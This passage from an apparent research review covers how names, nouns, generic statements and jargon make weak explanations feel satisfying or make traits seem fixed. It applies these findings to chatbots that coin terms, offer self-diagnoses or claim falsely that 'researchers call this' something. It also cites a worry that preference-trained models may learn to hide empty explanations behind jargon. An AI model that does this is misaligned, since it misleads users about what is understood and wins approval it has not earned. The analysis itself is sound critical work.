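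The researchers have better evidence for a lasting change in memory than for a lasting sense of explanation. After a week, the name still had significant effects on blame and on expectations about how others would behave, but not on satisfaction with the explanation. The researchers argue that the effect on satisfaction persisted, since the results after a week did not differ reliably from the immediate ones, but they calculated that the study had only about a 32 per cent chance of detecting such a difference. The questions a week later also matched the version each student had originally read, so students in the name group probably saw "depathapy" again while giving their ratings. The students wrote down what they remembered before they saw those questions, so their recollections don't have this problem.

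A name may continue to affect how people group things even after they learn it was worthless. Foroni and Rothbart (2012) asked people to judge how similar silhouettes of women's bodies were. Silhouettes with the same label seemed more alike than those with different labels. When the experimenters removed the labels, the effect shrank but did not disappear, and it made no difference whether they had simply dropped the labels or had challenged their validity. Judging silhouettes is very different from forming opinions about colleagues, but an employee who learns that nobody else uses the term "consent drift" might likewise still see the sighs, the remark by the coffee machine and the abandoned plan as instances of one thing.

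### Words that other people use

Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman, psychologists then at Brown University, explain differently why labels persuade. They think people treat a label as a pointer to what their community knows, so it should matter a great deal whether other people accept and use the label. Hemmatian and Sloman call this the label's entrenchment.

*Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* (Sloman, Patterson and Barbey, 2021) describes a typical example. Participants learned that "Carimaeric" refers to stars whose size and brightness vary over time. Someone then asks why a particular star varies in this way and is told it is because the star is Carimaeric. The answer tells the person nothing, since varying in this way is all that "Carimaeric" means. Participants nevertheless thought the answer was better if the word was entrenched in a community.

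Hemmatian and Sloman (2019), in *Explaining without Information*, summarise four experiments of this kind. In the first two, people found explanations less comprehensive and less natural when the label was unentrenched, meaning not in common use. This held whatever other information came with the label, and even when the label merely named the thing to be explained. In the other two, the unentrenched labels came from groups of experts who had discovered the phenomenon. People still preferred labels in common use, so an expert source was not enough to make up for the lack of a community using the label. The experiments also gave the researchers grounds to rule out simpler explanations, such as that entrenched labels were just more familiar.

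Most participants in the last two experiments could not report that entrenchment had influenced their ratings. Hemmatian and Sloman think that people rely on entrenchment out of habit. Widely used words often have useful knowledge behind them, so people learn to trust them and continue to do so even when no such knowledge exists. If so, asking chatbot users whether a term impressed them because it sounded established would not reveal much.

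### Diagnoses and political labels

Diagnosis is a harder test because clinicians have professional reasons to care whether a label explains anything. Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value*, wrote scenarios about invented conditions. In one, a psychiatrist has a patient with unfounded worries about parasites and asks two colleagues why the patient has these symptoms. One replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." In one version, the colleagues had found that mental health experts already accept this name, while in the other, they had found no record of the condition and named it themselves. Both versions included a statement that nothing else is known about perreptophobia.

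About 360 members of the public took part in each of the first two experiments, and they thought that the accepted name answered John's question better. In the second experiment, Hemmatian and colleagues told some participants that a condition's symptoms occur together by accident and have no common cause. Common use of the name still made the explanation seem better to them, and it also made them more inclined to believe in a common cause.

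To check whether participants only meant that an accepted name is useful for talking to other doctors, the researchers asked a further group separately how likely people were to use the name in conversation and how well it explained the symptoms. They also told this group outright that the name did not help to describe, predict or treat anything, and confirmed that participants had accepted this. Participants still gave higher answers to both questions when the name was in common use.

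Mental health professionals were more critical. They rated all the uninformative explanations poorly, but they too preferred the accepted names. The evidence for this preference is weaker than it is for the public. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.039), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. It also disappeared when the order of the scenarios drew the professionals' attention to what the researchers were varying, which did not happen with the public. The sample size is also unclear, because the researchers' poster gives 201, but the total for all four experiments implies 132. If the finding holds up, expertise helps people recognise an empty explanation, but experts may still need a reminder to ignore how popular the word is.

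In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman (2025) ran four experiments with American partisans, again using circular explanations. Democrats and Republicans both rated an explanation as more informative if its label was entrenched in a political community, even the opposing party, than if no community used it. But they found the explanation more persuasive if the label belonged to their own side. So acceptance by almost any group seems to give a word some explanatory weight, and more if people identify with the group.

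### Do the accounts conflict?

The experiments mostly make different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Giffin and colleagues compared a name with no name, while Hemmatian and Sloman mainly compared an entrenched name with an unentrenched one. A name could bring some satisfaction by itself and more when other people use it.

Each account still does not easily explain some of the other's results. If labels persuade only by pointing to a community, it is hard to see why "Depathapy" worked. The stories mentioned no community, and readers didn't reliably rate the named disorder as better recognised. Readers may have assumed a community without thinking about it, and there is a hint of this in the data. In all three of Giffin and colleagues' experiments, the group that saw the name gave slightly higher average ratings when asked whether experts recognised the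 disorder and whether a professional had diagnosed it. None of the differences was significant, but a small effect could have gone undetected.

The hidden-cause account has the opposite problem. "Perreptophobia" is a name in both versions of John's story, so if any name suggested a cause equally well, common use should have made no difference. The account could still hold if people find a cause more plausible when a community has accepted the name, and the experiments on diagnoses found that increase in belief. On this combined view, the employee hears a term, assumes that other people use it, supposes that they wouldn't use it unless it referred to a real cause, and so feels that the meetings have been explained. But nobody has tested that whole sequence, and the missing common-cause effect in Russia is a reason to doubt one part of it.

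To separate the accounts, an experimenter would need to compare no name, an openly coined name and an accepted name in one study, and tell half of each group what causes the behaviour. If names work only by suggesting causes, stating the cause should remove the advantage of having a name and any further advantage of an accepted one. If an accepted name keeps its advantage even among people told the cause, they must be getting something from the community's acceptance besides a suggested cause.

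### "Researchers call this consent drift"

The accounts lead to different expectations about a chatbot's choice of words. Suppose the chatbot describes the employee's meetings the same way each time and changes only how it introduces the term.

| The chatbot's wording | If a name suggests a hidden cause | If a name points to a community's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A description with no name | No gain | No gain |
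| "I'd call this consent drift" | Some gain | Little or no gain |
| "This is consent drift" | Some gain | A gain if the employee assumes that others use the term |
| "Researchers call this consent drift" | Little further gain | The largest gain |

These are only predictions, and the combined view implies gains at every step after the description. The third wording may be the most important in practice. In the experiments on entrenchment, the scenarios told participants whether a community had accepted the label, but a chatbot often uses a term without saying where it came from. Since most words people meet do belong to some community, the employee will naturally guess that this one does too. If the community account is right, a term the chatbot openly coins should be safer. On the hidden-cause account, it would still make the meetings seem better explained than they are, unless the chatbot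 also said what makes people nod. If the reply suggested a specific cause, such as fear of the manager, the name should add less, and the employee would have something to check.

In Aslanov and colleagues' account, a name's effect also depends on what the word brings to mind. "Depathapy" resembles the names of real diseases, and readers treated it as one. "Consent drift" sounds more like management theory, so it might lead the employee to think of organisations that slowly go wrong and consultants who know how to fix them. The words inside a coined term matter too. *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical*, a philosophy paper about how to introduce new concepts, gives "mansplaining" and "sexual harassment" as examples of labels that teach people something by combining ideas they already know. It also warns that a label can inform one person and mislead another. The word "drift" could mislead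 the employee by suggesting change over time, an effect that neither the hidden-cause account nor the community account would predict.

"Researchers call this" goes further than the other wordings because it claims that researchers use the word, which is false for "consent drift". The experiments with expert discoverers suggest that some of the phrase's effect comes from the present tense. "Two researchers coined this term last month" also mentions experts, but an employee would learn from it that hardly anybody uses the word yet. If the findings about partisans extend to researchers, even an employee who distrusts academics would find the explanation somewhat more informative after hearing that researchers use the term, though perhaps not much more persuasive.

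## Does a name make a trait, a feeling or a preference seem fixed?

A noun often makes a trait or preference seem more lasting than a verb does, even when both describe the same behaviour. Naming a feeling has less consistent effects. It can calm people, but it can also make the feeling harder to reinterpret. Applying these findings to chatbots is again an inference. Suppose the employee who worries about the meetings adds, "I usually just go along with the plan myself." A chatbot might reply, "You tend to avoid conflict at work," or "You sound like a conflict-avoider." Both replies rest on the same sentence, but the second describes what kind of person the employee is.

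### Carrot-eaters

In *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, Gelman and Heyman (1999) told 115 five- and seven-year-olds about people with particular habits, such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half of the children also heard a noun for each person ("She is a carrot-eater"). The others heard a verb phrase instead, for example that Rose eats carrots whenever she can. The children who heard the noun were more likely to expect Rose to eat carrots later, and to eat them even if her parents did not encourage her.

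"Carrot-eater" is little more than a coined name. It repeats words from the description and doesn't hint at experts or a community, so the children were probably reacting to the grammar. If anything, "whenever she can" suggests more enthusiasm than the noun does.

Nouns may have this effect because they sort people into separate categories. Foroni and Rothbart (2011) suggest that a noun brings to mind an extreme example of a category, while an adjective might evoke an average one. They also mention a proposal that nouns discourage people from classifying the same person in another way. An employee who avoids conflict at work may argue happily with a landlord, but calling them a "conflict-avoider" suggests that they never argue with anybody. Adults draw wider conclusions from nouns too. In a 2005 experiment by Yamauchi, described by Giffin and colleagues, people were more willing to guess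 at the other attributes of a woman named Linda after reading that she "is a feminist" than after reading that she believes in and supports feminism.

Not every name makes behaviour seem permanent. The invented disorder "Depathapy" did not, even though Giffin and colleagues modelled their questions about the past and future on the carrot study. One likely reason is that both versions of their stories mentioned a "tendency", which already implies that the behaviour will recur. Another may be that Randy is said to *have* Depathapy, and people can get over things they have, whereas Rose is said to *be* a carrot-eater. If the second reason is right, "conflict-avoider" should make the employee's habit seem more permanent than "consent drift" makes the office's problem seem.

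### From one Zarpie to all of them

A chatbot that offers a noun will usually define it too, perhaps by adding, "Conflict-avoiders agree in the moment and feel resentful later." Linguists call such a sentence a generic, a statement about a whole category that doesn't specify how many members it applies to. Generics seem to encourage psychological essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) gives "tiger", "boy" and "gold" as examples of categories that people think of this way.

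Gelman, Ware and Kleinberg (2010) tested the effect of generics by introducing children and adults to an imaginary group of people, the Zarpies. Participants met the Zarpies one at a time, each with some odd feature. Depending on their experimental group, they heard "Zarpies love to eat flowers", "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers" or "This one loves to eat flowers". *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reviews this and later experiments of the same type.

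Those who heard the generics were more likely to believe that Zarpies are born loving flowers and will grow up that way wherever they live. They also thought more Zarpies shared the feature, and that an individual Zarpie could not easily be different. These beliefs lasted for at least several days. The sentences about "this Zarpie" also contained the name, so the name alone did not produce the full effect. In a study of parents' conversations with their children, the children's essentialism about gender was related to the share of the parents' gender labels that were generic, but not to how often the parents used gender labels overall. If the same holds for chatbots, a general definition may do more than the term itself to make a trait seem fixed.

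Generics are also hard to disprove. As *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) points out, one boy who ignores trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". People will even accept a generic that is true of only a minority. Rhodes and colleagues give the example of a policy supported by 25 per cent of Democrats and 5 per cent of Republicans. People who know these figures tend to accept "Democrats support the policy" but reject "Most Democrats support the policy". But people who hear an unfamiliar generic tend to assume it applies to many members of the group. So the employee might accept the sentence about resentment because it fits a few acquaintances, and then expect it to be true of conflict-avoiders in general.

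Arguing about the details may not help. In another experiment, children listened to two speakers disagree. In one version, the first said that Zarpies have striped hair and the second answered, "No they don't!" In the other, the second speaker objected to the generalisation and said that only *this* Zarpie has striped hair. Children became more essentialist in the first version because both speakers were still talking about Zarpies in general, even though the children had learned nothing definite about them. Similarly, if the employee objects, "But I argue with my sister all the time," and the chatbot answers that many conflict-avoiders are more open with family, they have revised the description but still treat conflict-avoiders as a type.

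### A real type without an inner nature

Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, object that this research conflates two beliefs. People may believe that a category is a "kind", meaning that its members share many features for some reason, so knowing about one member helps predict what another is like. Tigers are a kind in this sense, unlike white things. Essentialism is the further belief that the reason lies inside the members. People can hold the first belief without the second. For example, judges resemble one another in many ways, but hardly anyone thinks they were born that way.

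In four studies with 739 adults, Noyes and Keil (*Generics designate kinds but not always essences*, 2019) tested whether generic statements lead people to see a category as a kind, and whether they lead people to believe its members share an essence. The statements had a stronger effect on the first belief. They increased belief in an essence only when they described biological features, such as men growing beards. Statements about social features, such as women being underpaid, led participants to think of causes other than an essence.

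In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (2020), the same researchers then tried this with 240 American children aged 4 to 9, who learned about another imaginary group, the Vawnsies. Some heard biological generics, such as that Vawnsies feel sick when they drink milk, and others heard cultural ones, such as that Vawnsies believe fish talk to God. To measure belief in a kind, the researchers asked whether a Vawnsie had a certain feature *because* he was a Vawnsie. To measure essentialism, they asked whether a baby with a Vawnsie mother and an American upbringing would have Vawnsie features when it was older.

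| | Biological generics | Cultural generics |
|---|---|---|
| He has the feature because he is a Vawnsie | 91% | 84% |
| The baby will have Vawnsie features | 65% | 27% |

The children in both groups accepted "because he's a Vawnsie" as an explanation, but mostly expected the baby to inherit the features only when they were biological. The four- and five-year-olds did not distinguish biological features from the others. They did not default to essentialism, though, as they said the baby would have Vawnsie features only 38 per cent of the time.

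Rhodes and colleagues reply that essentialism has several parts, so a null result on one is weak evidence about the others. They also cite an experiment in which children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because other people teach them to paint stripes in it. These children still saw the group as more innate and inflexible than did children who heard the same explanation about one Zarpie at a time. The two teams still disagree about children. Most research on how generics produce essentialism has studied fairly well-off, majority-race children in the United States.

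There is less disagreement about adults. Rhodes and colleagues accept that adults pay more attention to what a generic describes, and that biological generics, but not social ones, make them see features as innate. So a chatbot's general statements about conflict-avoiders will probably make an adult user think such a type exists. Whether the user thinks the type is inborn should depend on the explanation. "Conflict-avoiders have sensitive nervous systems" would encourage that belief much more than "Conflict-avoiders have often worked for managers who punished disagreement."

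### Nouns for oneself

In all these experiments, people judged somebody else. The human evidence closest to a chatbot conversation is *Being what you say* (Walton and Banaji, 2004), which asked college students about their own preferences. When students described a preference with a noun, as in "I am a basketball fan", they rated it as stronger, more stable and more resilient than when they used a verb, as in "I watch basketball a lot". The wording changed how they interpreted what they already knew about themselves.

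The employee who starts saying "I'm a conflict-avoider" is doing something similar. The word may influence them more, because people generally know whether they like basketball but may be much less sure whether they avoid conflict more than others do. On the other hand, people can reject a chatbot's noun, and "conflict-avoider" is less flattering than "basketball fan". The experiment also concerns how people rate a preference and doesn't show whether they then act differently.

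A well-known study seemed to show that it does. In *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, Bryan, Walton, Rogers and Dweck (2011) gave Americans a ten-question survey shortly before an election. One group answered questions about being "a voter", such as how important it was to them to be a voter in the coming election. The other group answered the same questions about voting. The researchers then looked up who had voted. In California in 2008, 95.5 per cent of those asked about being a voter had voted, against 81.8 per cent of those asked about voting. In New Jersey the next year, the figures were 89.9 and 79.0 per cent.

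These are huge effects for a change in wording. A typical piece of nonpartisan mail raises turnout by about half a percentage point, according to an analysis cited by Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) in *Field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*. The samples were also small, with 88 people in California and 214 in New Jersey. Gerber, Huber and colleagues tried the same survey by telephone in the four days before the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. They reached 4,468 people, and 30.1 per cent of the noun group voted, compared with 31.1 per cent of the verb group. The result was precise enough to make it unlikely that the noun raised turnout by more than about two percentage points.

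But the noun did change the answers people gave on the telephone. The noun group was more positive about taking part in the election on seven of the ten questions and on the survey as a whole. People may have felt more committed without acting on it, or "How important is it to you to be a voter?" may just be a slightly different question from "How important is it to you to vote?" Either way, self-reports are a poor substitute for observing behavior.

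The original researchers did not accept the result. Three of the four argued that a replication must take place where being a voter matters enough to motivate people, and that a primary election may not qualify. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien argued in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019) that flexible choices of design and analysis make it easy to miss real effects. They reanalysed the replication data and found a significant advantage for the noun. *Christopher J Bryan claims replicators p hack to get non significant results*, a 2019 post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of research, disputed their claims about replicators' motives.

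Gerber and colleagues ran another test, in a prominent election, to address the objection about context. *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (2020) reports that the noun still had no advantage, even in competitive states. FORRT's record of *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this failure and another from 2017. The same team led all three unsuccessful attempts, so a replication by another team would be useful. For now, there is little reason to think that calling people voters gets them to vote. The failed replications are a reason not to assume that a self-applied noun changes behaviour, but they do not test Walton and Banaji's finding about how stable a preference seems.

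### Lasting and true are different

A child who hears that Rose is a carrot-eater has no reason to doubt that Rose eats carrots, because the experimenter has said so. The noun changes only how long the child expects the habit to last. The employee has two things to be unsure about. One is whether they really avoid conflict more than most people, and the other is whether they will still do so in five years. Leaving aside the chance of picking up the habit later, the two combine like this:

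chance of avoiding conflict in five years = chance of doing so now × chance that the habit lasts

Suppose an employee is 60 per cent sure that they avoid conflict, and thinks such a habit has a 50 per cent chance of lasting. The chance that they avoid conflict now and will keep doing so is then 30 per cent. If the word "conflict-avoider" raises the second figure to 80 per cent, that chance rises to 48 per cent, although the employee is no surer that they avoid conflict now. A survey that asked only "How sure are you that you avoid conflict?" would miss this effect.

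The higher forecast would still count as hardening, because it is a factual belief about the future and the employee has no new evidence for it. But it need not be irrational. When a friend calls someone "a runner", the friend has probably seen more than one run, so the noun is some evidence that the person runs regularly. Children seem to consider what a speaker knows. In one experiment, they heard that Zarpies are good at painting and concluded that another group, the Gorps, are not, presumably because the speaker could have mentioned both. They did so reliably only if they expected the speaker to know about both groups. A chatbot knows less about the employee's habits than a friend would, though it may seem to know as much.

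A trait that seems lasting may also come to seem better supported. After arguing with the manager, the employee might doubt the description "tends to avoid conflict" but treat the argument as an exception to "conflict-avoider." Generics allow for such exceptions. The experiments with nouns and generics did not test whether this happens with people's beliefs about themselves, so it is still a guess that seeing a trait as lasting makes people more confident that they have it.

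### Naming a feeling

Feelings pass more quickly than traits, so a name has less time to make them seem permanent, but it can still change how people respond to them. In *Putting Feelings Into Words* (2007), Lieberman and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at photographs of emotional faces. In some trials, participants chose a word for the emotion, such as "angry" or "scared". In others, they chose a first name that suited the person's sex. When participants named the emotion, the amygdala, which responds to threats and other emotional events, was less active than when they chose a first name, and part of the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control, was more active.

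Naming an emotion, which psychologists call affect labelling, has been linked to lower activity in the amygdala. This helps explain the common advice to put a bad feeling into words. But the participants were naming the expression on a stranger's face rather than their own feelings, and amygdala activity is only an indirect sign of how upset a person is.

In *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies of Emotion Regulation*, Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021) showed people unpleasant pictures and asked some of them to reinterpret what they saw, for instance by supposing that an injured person would recover. Participants who named their emotion before reinterpreting the picture felt worse afterwards than those who only reinterpreted it. In a second experiment, naming an emotion also made it harder to accept. The researchers suggest that naming a feeling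 settles what it is, which makes it harder to understand in other ways.

The two results are compatible, because the first concerns naming a feeling alone and the second concerns naming it and then trying to change it. Order may matter a good deal in a chat. If the employee types "I feel weird about today's meeting" and the chatbot answers "That sounds like resentment," the word could bring some relief but also make it harder for the employee to consider afterwards that the manager was only tired.

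The choice of word matters too. Resentment implies having been wronged, so an employee who accepts the word has partly accepted that someone wronged them. "Disappointment" would imply less about the manager. Lieberman's experiment used faces showing recognisable emotions, and Nook's used plainly unpleasant pictures, so neither shows what happens when somebody accepts a poorly chosen name for a vague feeling of their own.

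### Diagnosing oneself

A diagnosis can affect how people see their feelings and their character. In *Depression self-labeling in U.S. college students*, Ahuvia and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,423 students, about a fifth of whom thought they had depression. Compared with students who had equally severe symptoms but did not use the label, these students felt they had less control over their depression. They were also less likely to cope by looking for a more positive view of events, and more likely to dwell on how terrible things were.

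This fits the idea that a label makes a condition seem fixed, but a survey cannot show whether the label came before the feeling of having less control. Students who feel they have no control over their mood may be more likely to decide they have depression. Others who use the label may have been ill several times before. Adjusting for current symptoms does not account for those past episodes, and a student with a long history of depression may be right to feel less in control.

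Experiments on names for disorders support parts of the idea. Giffin and colleagues describe a study by Ahn and colleagues (2013) in which some people read that three symptoms were the official criteria for a disorder called "BLV". Others read that about 500 people just happened to have all three. The first group thought it more likely that the symptoms had a single cause, but the official criteria may have contributed to this as well as the name. People also tend to regard conditions they believe to be genetic as unchangeable. They might therefore infer a biological cause from a diagnostic name, and permanence from the biological cause. But the results for "Depathapy" suggest that people who infer a biological cause don't always infer permanence.

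In *The Rumpelstiltskin effect* (2025), Levinovitz and Aftab argue that receiving a diagnosis can relieve distress by itself, apart from any treatment it leads to. They take the name from the fairy tale in which a queen frees herself from an imp by learning his name. A diagnosis may give people a new way to understand their difficulties and show them that they are neither alone nor to blame. It can also do harm, they recognise, for instance if people begin to see themselves mainly as patients. They argue for taking the effect seriously and studying it, but they do not measure how common or how strong it is.

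A wrong diagnosis may bring just as much relief. Someone whose exhaustion comes from an untreated thyroid problem could be comforted by being told that they have "burnout". So relief does not show that the name is correct, although a person who has just been given one may easily think it does. Levinovitz and Aftab are writing about diagnoses from clinicians, who can examine a patient and order tests, whereas a chatbot can offer the same name after a paragraph of description.

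People are already using chatbots this way. The American Psychological Association surveyed licensed psychologists in April 2026, and its news release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, reports that 39 per cent had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. This figure doesn't show what share of patients do so, because a psychologist with one such patient counts the same as a psychologist with thirty. Only 1,242 of the more than 22,000 psychologists invited took part, and those with something to say about chatbots may have been more likely to answer.

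A different organisation, the American Counseling Association, surveyed the public. Its *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) reports that more than 52 per cent of consumers had used AI to diagnose themselves with a mental health condition. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because one covers professionals who have encountered self-diagnosis and the other covers people who report doing it. "Self-diagnose" can also mean anything from idly checking a list of symptoms to adopting a diagnosis as part of one's identity.

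In an American Psychological Association survey, 68 per cent of psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots said they had discussed or noticed that patients felt supported or validated by the chatbots. A chatbot can make patients feel validated and still be wrong about a diagnosis, but patients who mention the diagnosis to a psychologist have someone who can check it. The association notes that its survey leaves out people who ask chatbots about their mental health and never see a professional. If a chatbot's diagnosis brings enough relief, some people may see no need to ask anyone else.

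## Why does technical wording feel like understanding?

Technical wording can make a weak explanation more satisfying, apparently because readers assume that unfamiliar terms fill the gaps. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) provides the main evidence, from nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people. The experiments tested jargon, specialist wording that a lay reader cannot fully interpret. Participants read short texts about science, and none of them was defending a hunch or talking to a chatbot.

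### Crushed candy

Some hard candy gives off light when it is crushed. Cruz and Lombrozo wrote a circular explanation of this: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." In a second version, they added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Someone who knows that electrons are leptons would learn a little from this, but most readers would not. In a third version, they replaced some of the plain words with jargon, so the text stayed about as short as the first.

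In Study 1A, 737 people rated circular explanations of the candy, of the "diamonds" that form in wine, and of a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. Each person saw one explanation in each style. Studies 1B and 1C used fuller explanations of the same three things. The complete explanation of the candy, for example, described how crushing sugar produces static electricity and how the discharged energy becomes visible light. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7 and come from the researchers' statistical models.

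| | Plain wording | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, circular explanation | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Satisfaction, partial explanation | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Satisfaction, complete explanation | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensibility, circular explanation | 4.25 | 4.15 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensibility, partial explanation | 4.82 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Comprehensibility, complete explanation | 5.23 | 4.68 | 4.40 |

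Adding jargon to a circular explanation raised satisfaction by 0.68 points. Adding it to fuller explanations had no reliable effect, and replacing their plain words with jargon made them less satisfying. Even with jargon, the circular explanation scored well below a plain, complete one. The jargon closed about two fifths of the gap, although different people rated the two kinds of explanation.

Jargon also made the texts harder to understand, except when it was added to a circular explanation, where the drop in comprehensibility was too small to distinguish from chance. When jargon instead replaced plain words in a circular explanation, people found the result both more satisfying and less comprehensible.

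If the same holds for chatbots, the risk is greatest when the chatbot has little explanation to offer. If it can't explain why people nod, for example, a technical term could hide that. If the reply gave a specific reason, technical wording would not make it more appealing and might make it less so.

Cruz and Lombrozo worry that language models trained on what people like may learn to use jargon this way, but they did not test any models. Their results suggest that such training would discourage jargon in good explanations and encourage it in bad ones, if the people rating the replies resemble the study's participants.

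### The missing piece

Cruz and Lombrozo think that even lay readers notice when a plain circular explanation gives no reason, but assume that an unfamiliar term supplies one. "People here go along with plans because that's what people here do" sounds empty to almost anyone. If the sentence ends with "because of consent drift" instead, readers may take the term for a reason, even if it only renames the behavior.

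In Study 2A, the researchers asked 1,014 people to what extent each explanation had gaps, meaning that it lacked information needed to make it complete. Adding jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps and raised satisfaction with them by 0.80 points. For complete explanations, jargon had a weaker effect on perceived gaps and did not change satisfaction.

Studies 2B and 2C repeated the test with meaningless words. For 2B, the researchers scrambled "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" into "dryholysis and egenacidosis", and checked online that neither was a real word. For 2C, they also removed ordinary words that might help a reader, such as the "repair" in "base excision repair", which became "bensatonicity". They put these explanations into mock social media posts, and each of 1,012 participants rated only one. The invented words still made circular explanations more satisfying.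 Because the words had no meaning, understanding them cannot have produced the effect.

To find out how much of the effect went along with the perceived gaps, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some other measurement and a remainder:

effect through gaps = effect of jargon on perceived gaps × effect of perceived gaps on satisfaction

In Study 2C, jargon lowered the gap rating by 0.44 points, and each additional point on the gap scale went with 0.65 points less satisfaction. Multiplying −0.44 by −0.65 gives about 0.29 points on the satisfaction scale.

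| Experiment | Effect on satisfaction through perceived gaps | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 2A, real jargon | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 2B, scrambled words | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2C, invented words in posts | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The remainders in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The 0.37 may be a misprint for a value nearer 0.32, which would fit both the total of 0.80 and the paper's range of error.

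The invented words had at most about half the effect of the real ones. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but real jargon may be more appealing because it sounds familiar or conveys a little information.

As with beliefs about hidden causes, people may have liked the explanation first and then been generous about its gaps, even though the questionnaire asked about gaps first. The researchers did test another possibility, that jargon works by making the writer seem more expert. Jargon made the writers of both circular and complete explanations seem more expert, though the effect was stronger for circular ones. If seeming expert were enough, jargon should also have made the complete explanations more satisfying, but it did not.

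If the gap account is right, invented names such as "Depathapy" should help most when the rest of the explanation is poor. The account also fits the idea that a name hints at a hidden cause, because circular explanations often lack one.

### Asking for what is missing

If readers assume that jargon fills a gap, making them look for the missing information should weaken the effect. In Study 3A, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds on a question about it, and then rated the explanation again. People who had read about the candles, for instance, had to say how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. The answer was in the complete explanation but not in the circular one.

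For circular explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. Only about half of this drop came from lower ratings of the explanations with jargon, and the rest came from higher ratings of the plain ones. We would not expect ratings of the plain explanations to rise if the question had simply exposed a gap in both.

Study 3B had a clearer result. In it, 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5, mostly because ratings of the explanations with jargon dropped by 0.42. Neither exercise eliminated the advantage. The employee could similarly try to explain how consent drift makes the first person at the table keep quiet, but may still like the term afterwards.

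### Predicting one's own explanation

People in Study 3B also estimated how someone else would rate their explanations. Before writing, they expected to do about 0.8 points better on topics they had read about in jargon. After writing, they thought they had done only about 0.2 points better.

Explanations from 374 people passed a quality check. Only 22.3 per cent of those written after reading jargon contained any jargon. In Study 4, another 421 people rated these explanations.

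| What the writer had read | Writer's prediction before writing | Writer's estimate after writing | Other people's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 2.81 | 2.97 | 3.31 |
| Jargon, which the writer left out | 3.60 | 3.13 | 3.45 |
| Jargon, which the writer reused | 3.91 | 3.59 | 4.23 |

Writers generally underestimated their explanations, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would lead people to overestimate them. The only overestimate in the table was 0.15 points, made before writing by the people who later left out the jargon.

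In an unplanned analysis, the researchers then tested whether writers who expected high ratings received them. For people who left out the jargon, the correlation between prediction and rating was close to zero before writing (0.06) and 0.16 afterwards. For people who had read plain wording, it rose from 0.15 to 0.30. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that those who failed to reproduce the jargon were "uniquely uncalibrated" until they tried to explain. That is a strong phrase for a difference between 0.06 and 0.15. They tested whether each correlation differed from zero, but not whether the two differed from each other, so the difference could be chance.

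They also use "calibration" to mean something looser than a match between confidence and accuracy. Lay people rated the explanations, and they presumably liked jargon as much as everyone else, so a high rating doesn't show that an explanation was right. The explanations that reused the jargon got the highest ratings. An employee who repeats "consent drift" to a colleague may likewise get credit for understanding the meetings, which would help with the fifth step, defending the belief. But the writers in Study 3B chose whether to reuse the jargon, and those who did may have been better at explaining things anyway.

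### A sentence about the brain

Psychologists had already seen a similar effect with references to the brain. In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining another point of view. The bad one restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also included irrelevant references to brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry". The brain references improved the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts.

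The brain references made the explanations longer, and the length alone might have impressed people. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested 322 people and found that length and neuroscience each independently added to satisfaction. According to a summary of this research in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, any reference to the brain had the effect, even without neuroscience jargon. That complicates the comparison with leptons, since everyone knows the word "brain". Perhaps readers assume that the real cause of behaviour must be in the brain. If so, when a chatbot tells the employee "your brain is detecting a threat", the word "brain" might make the explanation more satisfying even without technical terms.

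*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study that tested the effect again in English and German, using the same 18 findings. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 participants but got usable ratings from 430. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. The researchers thought this difference was surprisingly small, given that the bad explanations explained nothing.

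The brain sentence raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Väth and colleagues' statistical model implies that, for people with no qualification beyond a high school diploma, the sentence raised ratings about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. It barely raised ratings among people with a science degree, and people with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field tended to rate the explanation lower because of it. The researchers conclude that their results broadly confirm the earlier research.

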